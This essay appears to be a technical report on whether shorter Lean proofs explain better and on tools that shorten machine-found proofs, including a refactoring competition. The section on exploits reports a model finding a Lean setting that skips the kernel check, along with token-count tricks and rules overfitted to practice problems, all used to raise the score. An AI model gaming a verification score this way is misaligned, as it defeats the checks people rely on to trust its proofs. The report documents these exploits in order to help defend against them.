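Other philosophers doubt that explanation is an objective property of proofs. Michael Resnik and David Kushner argued in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on context. More recent accounts define an explanatory proof as one that gives a reader understanding. According to Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos, such a proof is likely to direct attention to the important part, help the reader organize the information and avoid overloading working memory. A shorter proof can reduce the load on working memory, but a dense one can increase it by making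 readers reconstruct what it omits.

### What mathematicians say

In *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians to rate how well each of 80 adjectives described a proof they had recently read. The ratings varied along four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. "Beautiful" was almost unrelated to "simple", with a correlation of 0.08, contrary to a common view. "Elegant" and "simple" had a correlation of 0.15.

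Their statistical model also implies correlations between "explanatory" and several words related to length:

| Adjective | Implied correlation with "explanatory" |
|---|---|
| Clear | 0.37 |
| Simple | 0.22 |
| Minimal | 0.11 |
| Dense | −0.15 |

These figures are rough because they come from multiplying and adding the model's coefficients, and the model accounts for only 45% of the variation in the ratings. They suggest that mathematicians associate explanation with clarity much more than with minimalism. But none of the adjectives refers directly to length, and most participants were probably rating different theorems.

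Mathematicians may also disagree about the same proof. In Inglis and Aberdein's *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, 112 mathematicians rated a single proof and differed widely on all four dimensions, though "explanatory" was not among the adjectives in the study.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues tested explanation more directly by comparing nine proofs of one theorem, which is that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. They showed 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs and asked which one better explained why the theorem holds, regardless of the audience. Each mathematician judged 20 pairs, for a total of 760 comparisons. A statistical model turned these into scores, where 0 is the average:

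| Proof | Score |
|---|---|
| Elementary: rearranges and factors the equation, in prose | 1.52 |
| One line: states the factorization | 1.23 |
| Substitution: replaces x with y + 1 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction: shows that a third solution is impossible | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive: shows that no other x works | 0.56 |
| Two columns: the elementary proof in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | −0.25 |
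| Visual: reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Experimental: finds approximate solutions by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians largely agreed with each other. When Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split them into two groups and scored the proofs separately for each group, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95.

The one-line proof came second, so omitting routine algebra evidently did little harm. The comparison between the elementary and two-column proofs is more informative because they use the same argument. By the model's scores, a mathematician would prefer the less detailed version about 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hindered expert readers. Educational psychologists have found a similar effect, in which guidance that helps beginners hinders experts.

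But even the shortest proof didn't beat the elementary proof, which shows where the factorization comes from. The theorem is also a school exercise, and each method had only one example. Experts might miss the omitted steps in a harder proof and might agree less about which proof explains it best.

### The sum of the odd numbers

The sum of the first n odd numbers is n². For example, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The usual proof is by induction, which shows that the formula holds at the start and that, if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. In Lean, where the sum starts from i = 0, it could look like this:

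```lean
theorem sum_odd (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih =>
    rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]
    ring
```

The `rw` separates the last odd number from the sum and replaces the rest with k². The remaining goal is k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)², which `ring` proves.

A shorter version leaves both cases to automation:

```lean
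induction n <;> simp_all [Finset.sum_range_succ] <;> ring
```

The picture-based argument arranges n² dots in a square and divides them into L-shaped layers. Here is the square for n = 4, with each dot replaced by the number of its layer:

```text
4 4 4 4
3 3 3 4
2 2 3 4
1 2 3 4
```

The layers contain 1, 3, 5 and 7 dots. In general, layer k has k dots along the top and k down the side, with the corner in both, so it contains 2k − 1 dots.

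| Argument | Length | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 4 tactics | The formula passes from each number to the next |
| Automation | 3 tactics, or 1 if only the outermost command counts | Induction works |
| Picture | A diagram and a sentence | Why the total is a square, and where each odd number fits |

The picture is short on paper but would probably be the longest of the three in Lean, because a formal version would have to define the layers and prove that they fill the square without overlapping.

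Philosophers disagree about which argument explains more. Lange denies that proofs by induction are explanatory. He points out that an induction could also start at n = 5, by checking that the first five odd numbers add up to 25, then work upward by adding odd numbers and downward by subtracting them. If both inductions were explanatory, the case n = 1 would help to explain n = 5 and vice versa, which Lange considers circular. Alan Baker replies that the two kinds of induction aren't equally explanatory. James Robert Brown, whom Wilhelm quotes, thinks that induction is probably more explanatory than the picture for this theorem.

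The two arguments have the same central fact, though, which is that adding 2k + 1 turns k² into (k + 1)². The picture shows it as an extra layer around a square. The Lean induction uses it but never states it, so a reader has to run Lean and look at the goal before `ring`. Stating it first makes the proof one tactic longer:

```lean
have step : (k + 1) ^ 2 = k ^ 2 + (2 * k + 1) := by ring
rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih, step]
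```

These lines replace the last two in the original proof. The longer version is the better explanation because a reader can see why adding each new odd number gives the next square.

### Removing detours and removing reasons

Shortening a proof makes it a better explanation when it removes a detour. Wilhelm states the principle that if deleting lines from a proof leaves a valid proof of the same theorem from the same premises, the shorter proof is at least as explanatory. Most of the rewrites in the 30-tactic proof of x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) were such detours.

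The principle doesn't cover every deletion from a Lean script. Each line of Wilhelm's formal proofs is an axiom, a premise or the result of applying one simple rule to earlier lines, so every step is written out. In a Lean script, an automation tactic may fill in the deleted steps, so a shorter script can have a longer full proof, as happened when ProofOptimizer removed `try omega`.

A shorter proof is a worse explanation when it leaves out the reason the result is true. For example, ProofOptimizer dropped the formula u(n) = u(0) + n when it shortened a proof about a sequence. Automation still proves the theorem, but readers have to work out for themselves why it is true.

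Whether a step is a detour can also depend on the reader. The extra algebra in the two-column proof was probably a distraction for research mathematicians, but a student who can't yet factor a cubic may need it. Working through a small case first can also help someone understand the general argument, even if the logic doesn't require it. Wilhelm's principle is therefore more convincing if explanation is an objective relation between proofs, as Wilhelm assumes, than if it depends on what a particular reader understands.

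## Shortening proofs after they are found

A length penalty is most harmful while a prover is still looking for a proof. Developers can avoid this by rewarding only correctness in training, then using a separate program or model to shorten the accepted proofs. If a rewrite fails, the original proof is still available, so only some computation is wasted.

### The rewrite-and-recheck loop

The systems differ in how they propose rewrites, but they all run roughly the same loop:

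1. Record the theorem's statement, the accepted proof and its measurements, such as length and heartbeats.
2. Propose one or more rewrites of the current proof.
3. Discard any rewrite that changes the statement or uses a forbidden command such as `sorry`.
4. Run Lean on the others and discard those that fail.
5. Measure the valid rewrites. If the best one beats the current proof, put it in the current proof's place.
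6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or the rewrites stop helping.

The proposals don't have to come from a language model. Bourigault's program LeanPolish tries up to 15 shorter replacements, such as `ring` and `omega`, for each tactic that closes a goal. It also deletes facts that the proof never uses. One pass shortened Goedel-Prover-V2's miniF2F proofs by 19.7%. Running the program on its own output until nothing changed raised the reduction to 27.5%, partly because one edit can make another possible. For example, a new tactic may not need a fact that the old one used, so the program can delete that fact. On human-written Mathlib files, the reduction from a single pass was only 0.27%.

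ProofOptimizer runs the loop with a language model. Gu and colleagues used the version they had trained by expert iteration, which does better with many attempts than the version trained by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 64 rewrites of each proof in each of the first six rounds and 1,024 in each of the last two, or 2,432 in all. The larger rounds helped considerably. A rewrite that the model produces once in a thousand attempts has a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples and a 64% chance among 1,024.

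Average proof length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F (a 78% reduction) and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench (45%). The average reduction per proof was higher, at 87.9% and 57.2%, because long proofs shrank by a smaller percentage.

With about ten times as many samples, ProofOptimizer also shortened Seed-Prover's proofs from the 2025 olympiad:

| Problem | Original tokens | Shortened tokens | Saving |
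|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 43.8% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 51.7% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 53.8% |

The shortened proof of problem 1 still has more than 20,000 tokens, so few people will learn much from reading it.

Gu and colleagues also had Goedel-Prover-V2 repair failed rewrites, but this was less effective than sampling new ones. The model fixed 62% of the failed rewrites on miniF2F, but many of the repaired proofs were longer than the originals. Even after cleanup, only 4.8% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best rewrite ProofOptimizer had already found.

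### Retrieving strategies

Lean Refactor (May 2026) uses far fewer attempts and a larger model. Lu and colleagues collected over 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs and had a language model describe how each pair differed. After removing duplicates, they had 9,237 strategies. Each one has a description, the conditions under which it applies, instructions, an example, a measured effect on compilation time and a list of the Lean versions in which its shortened proofs work.

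To shorten a proof, the system searches this collection for strategies that match parts of it. A language model plans a series of edits, carries them out one at a time and uses Lean's error messages to fix failures. The system can make at most 30 model calls per proof.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the model, Lean Refactor shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 88.4% and PutnamBench proofs by 70.4%. On four human-written research projects, the reductions ranged from 20% to 34%. The PutnamBench result is well above ProofOptimizer's 57.2%. Much of that gap probably comes from the stronger model and the planning, since the same system without any strategies shortened the proofs by 62.0%.

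A user who cares about speed can have the system rank the matching strategies by their effect on compilation time. The table shows the average saving in compilation time with each way of choosing strategies:

| Strategies | miniF2F | miniF2F, seconds | PutnamBench | Putnam 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.02 | 36.3% | 49.5% |
| Random | 28.4% | 3.11 | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Closest match | −104.0% | 1.46 | 37.1% | 56.2% |
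| Matches ranked by speed | 30.2% | 3.14 | 42.6% | 60.1% |

Ranking by speed cut checking time by more than 30% on every benchmark, but most of that reduction also occurred without strategies. Using the closest matches reduced total checking time on miniF2F, but the ratio of a proof's new time to its old time averaged two because a few proofs became many times slower. Lu and colleagues describe a loop that keeps a rewrite if it compiles and is shorter, so even a very slow rewrite can replace the original. Ranking by speed makes such rewrites less likely, but checking the time before keeping a rewrite could rule them out.

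### Scoring length, work and compatibility together

Lean Refactor Arena, a competition at a workshop of the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference, combined three measures in one score. According to Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing*, the organizers wanted long proofs that take a lot of work to check and whose statements are identical in several versions of Lean. That way, if a proof works in one version and fails in another, the cause is the change of version rather than a change in the theorem.

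The final benchmark had 60 theorems with working proofs, ten from PutnamBench and ten from each of five Lean libraries. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, give the formula. Let t be the number of tokens in the new proof and h its heartbeats in the first version of Lean listed for the problem. Let t_ref and h_ref be the original proof's figures. If the new proof passes in k of the m listed versions, then

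L = 100(1 − t/t_ref)

H = 100(1 − h/h_ref)

C = 100k/m

S = (L + H + C)/3

The original proof has L = 0, H = 0 and C = 100, so it scores 33.3. A proof that fails in the first listed version scores zero.

Under the formula, removing one token raises L by 100/t_ref and removing one heartbeat raises H by 100/h_ref, so removing one token counts as much as removing h_ref/t_ref heartbeats. In *Compile-Gated Lean Proof Refactoring with Enterprise Agent Practices*, Cheng (2026) found that this ratio ranged from 1.4 to 16,013 across the 60 problems, with a median of 30. The same edit can therefore raise the score on one problem and lower it on another.

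Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak of EPFL, a Swiss university, used an open-weight Qwen model without further training. The model ran in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and could search the Lean libraries, measure slow steps and test drafts. The system kept a rewrite only if it passed in every listed version and raised S by more than 0.02. The search took almost 48 hours on four GPUs and reached an average score of 82.07. A program then ran 16 kinds of mechanical cleanup, which improved 28 proofs but raised the average only to 82.18.

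The final proofs passed all 127 combinations of proof and version, and the system placed first in the track for open models. (Cheng reports 82.55 for another entry in that track, but that is the competition's measurement, while 82.18 is the EPFL team's own.)

Cheng's main entry used commercial models and was limited to $3 per problem, of which it spent $2.77 on average. It scored 86.31 and was eighth at the deadline, when the leader had 92.57. Mechanical cleanup and the first stage of model calls produced more than 90% of the improvement for 39% of the money.

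### What the combined score leaves out

One of the Arena's theorems is about a type checker for a small programming language. It states that adding unused variables and renumbering the existing ones doesn't change an expression's type. The original proof has 41 lines, with a separate case for each kind of expression. Cheng's entry in the open-model track proved it in three lines.

The first line uses `fun_induction` to split the proof into the same cases as the type checker's definition. The second simplifies all of them with `simp_all`, and the third calls `grind` to finish what is left. Cheng's entry with the $3 cap used the same approach with slightly more text and much less work:

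| Proof | Tokens | Heartbeats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 209 | 17,562 | 33.33 |
| Open-model entry | 23 | 2,973 | 90.69 |
| Entry with the $3 cap | 25 | 1,657 | 92.86 |

Including heartbeats in the score helped here, because it favored the proof that took less computation to check over the shortest one. Organizing the proof around the definition is also a good idea. But a reader can no longer see which kind of expression needs the final argument, and the score doesn't penalize this.

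The capped entry's proof also cites `LExpr.typeCheck.eq_6`, an equation that Lean numbers automatically. If someone later adds a case near the start of the definition, that name could refer to a different equation. The compatibility score can't detect this weakness because it covers only a fixed list of existing versions.

A less compatible proof can score higher. If a problem lists two versions, a rewrite that fails in the second loses 50 points of C, but S still rises if the rewrite adds more than 50 points to L and H combined. Both teams prevented this by rejecting any rewrite that failed in a version where the current proof worked.

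The rules also forbid entries from adding declarations outside the proof. This excludes one of the improvements that Mathlib's reviewers value most, turning part of an argument into a general lemma that other proofs can cite.

Adding a measure of structure would not necessarily solve the problem. Ahuja and colleagues trained a version of their model, ImProver 2, to increase the number of separate subproofs. In one of their examples, the original proof applies a library lemma and finishes with `aesop`. The rewritten proof restates that lemma as a local fact, proves the lemma's condition as a second fact, and combines the two. It scores higher for modularity, but restating the lemma adds nothing. Another of their measures rewards proofs that name fewer lemmas, so a model can improve its score by leaving more of them for `simp` to find.

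### How entries exploited the score

The most serious exploit was a Lean setting, `debug.skipKernelTC`, that turns off the kernel's check. Cheng's open model found it first, and Cheng then used it on four problems in two uploads of the capped entry. The entry scored 87.13 with the setting and 86.24 without it, with otherwise similar processing. The setting raised H by about 3.8 points but lowered L by about 1.1, because it adds tokens.

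The Arena rejects proofs that contain certain words, such as `native_decide`, but accepted this setting. A false proof could have passed in the same way, though nothing suggests that these four were false. Cheng withdrew the setting before the final upload and recommends that the Arena also check which axioms each proof uses. That check would catch other tricks but not this one, because skipping the kernel doesn't add an axiom. The Arena could catch skipped kernel checks by running every finished proof term through the kernel in a separate program.

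Cheng records another false improvement. PhysLib, one of the benchmark's libraries, turns off Lean's warning about `sorry`. During development, an incomplete proof in that library looked like a gain of 5.63 points until Cheng forced the warning back on.

Other edits exploited the way the Arena counts tokens. Splitting a fact `t` into three named parts with the pattern `⟨a, b, c⟩` takes seven tokens, because each bracket and comma counts. A proof can instead refer to the parts as `t.1`, `t.2.1` and `t.2.2`, each of which counts as one token. This shortens the proof only by the Arena's count, and it removes names that might have helped a reader. Cheng's program made 15 such edits, which together raised the average score by 0.038, but most of the entry's gain came from other changes.

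Some of Cheng's rules worked only on the problems that had inspired them. One set of rules for reducing heartbeats raised the score on the practice problems from 90.910 to 91.484 but left the score on unseen problems unchanged at 81.079. Almost all of the rules in this set were templates of individual practice proofs, so Cheng deleted the set.

### Compared with a penalty during training

Rewriting proofs afterward preserves the incentive to explore, because the prover can attempt a 50-step proof of a hard theorem without losing reward for the extra steps. A rewriter can also take more risks than a prover, because the original proof is still available if a rewrite fails. When Ahuja and colleagues trained ImProver 2 to name fewer lemmas, for example, the share of theorems with a better rewrite rose from 4% to 11% after two rounds, while the share with a valid rewrite fell from 75% to 46%.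 The gain was worth that drop for a rewriter, but a prover with the same drop would leave many more theorems unproved.

The starting proof can limit the search, though, because a loop that accepts only improvements can't make a proof longer in one round to make it much shorter in the next. Cheng tried starting again with a new plan partway through the budget, and the score changed by −0.42 points, with a 95% interval from −1.08 to +0.24. Under a $3 cap, there was no sign that trying a new plan was worth its cost.

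The main disadvantage is the extra computation needed to rewrite each proof. A penalty adds almost no computation to an attempt, and shorter proofs may make training faster. Rewriting with the EPFL system took about 3.2 GPU-hours per proof. At Cheng's average price, shortening one proof for each of the 9,600 theorems in He and colleagues' training set would cost about $26,600. This is affordable for a library that people will maintain for years, but wasteful for proofs that nobody will use again.

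Rewriting also leaves the variety of the prover's attempts unchanged, although repeated training can make the rewriter worse. ImProver 2's average reduction in proof length rose for three rounds of training, then fell from 0.330 tactics per theorem to 0.299 in the fourth. Ahuja and colleagues kept the best version of the model from each series of rounds. Developers can also keep the best version of a prover, but a prover that has lost rare ways of finding proofs is harder to replace than a rewriter that has got worse.

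A rewriter can exploit a bad measure as easily as a prover can, but the damage is easier to undo. Cheng uploaded proofs that skipped the kernel check, then replaced them with another version within four hours. If a prover had learned to skip the check through a training reward, its developer would have had to block the setting that allowed it and probably retrain the prover.

### When shortened proofs become training data

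Training a prover on shortened proofs brings back the preference for brevity through examples. It doesn't bring back the incentive to give up early, because every example is a valid proof, but it can bring back the incentive to rely on automation. In the shortened proof that abc = −56, `nlinarith` finishes the argument without the values of b and c. A model trained on this proof may learn to skip similar steps on problems where `nlinarith` fails, which is already a common mistake.

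Bourigault's experiments suggest that a model can learn this habit even from carefully filtered examples. LeanPolish has a rule against replacing a step that names a lemma or gives an explicit term, unless the step is a longer block, and every edit in the training data followed this rule. When the trained model edited proofs by another prover, AxiomProver, it made 753 valid edits that used tactics from LeanPolish's list. Of these, 526 broke the rule, often by replacing an explicit term with automation.

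A likely reason is that the training data included only places where LeanPolish had made an edit, so it contained no examples of steps to leave alone. Enforcing the rule on the model's output reduced the saving from 3.65% to 2.38%. Training the model further on its own edits lowered its success rate from 74.9% to 72.9%, or to 70.7% when Bourigault used only replacements that followed the rule.

A model trained on search records can also learn something irrelevant. LeanPolish normally stops at the first tactic that works, so the successful tactic is always the last one it tried. A model that Bourigault trained to pick the successful tactic was right 100% of the time, but so was a rule that always picked the last one. When LeanPolish tried its whole list and recorded the results, the rule never picked the shortest acceptable tactic, while a newly trained model picked it 70.1% of the time.

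Gu and colleagues found a small gain on miniF2F from training on shortened proofs. This is encouraging, but many miniF2F problems suit automation, so the benchmark might not reveal a loss on other kinds of problems. A better test would use theorems that simple automation can't prove, like the ones in ProofOptimizer's training data.

### Design rules

The results support several rules for developers who want shorter or cheaper proofs:

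- Leave length out of the reward while the prover still fails often. If it has to be there, penalize only accepted proofs and don't divide by the standard deviation. In Yu's experiment with word problems, a penalty on every answer ruined accuracy with that division and did no harm without it.
- Run mechanical cleanup until nothing changes before paying for a model. On PutnamBench, this raised LeanPolish's saving from 6.1% to 16.1%.
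- Check every cost that matters before keeping a rewrite. Lean Refactor checked length but not time, and its closest-match strategies doubled the average miniF2F proof's relative compilation time. Selecting for heartbeats removed ProofOptimizer's slow outliers on miniF2F.
- Make compatibility a requirement instead of one part of an average. The EPFL system did this and still achieved large savings in length and heartbeats.
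- Recheck the finished proof with settings that the proof itself can't change. Turning off the kernel's check was worth 0.89 points in the Arena.
- Test rewriting rules on proofs that played no part in their design. Cheng's heartbeat rules gained 0.57 points on the practice problems and nothing on new ones.
- Protect the explicit steps that readers need, and accept somewhat longer proofs as the price. LeanPolish's rule gave up about a third of the trained model's saving on AxiomProver's proofs.
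- Keep the original proof after shortening it. When Lu and colleagues moved PutnamBench proofs to later versions of Lean, more of the originals than of the shortened proofs still worked.
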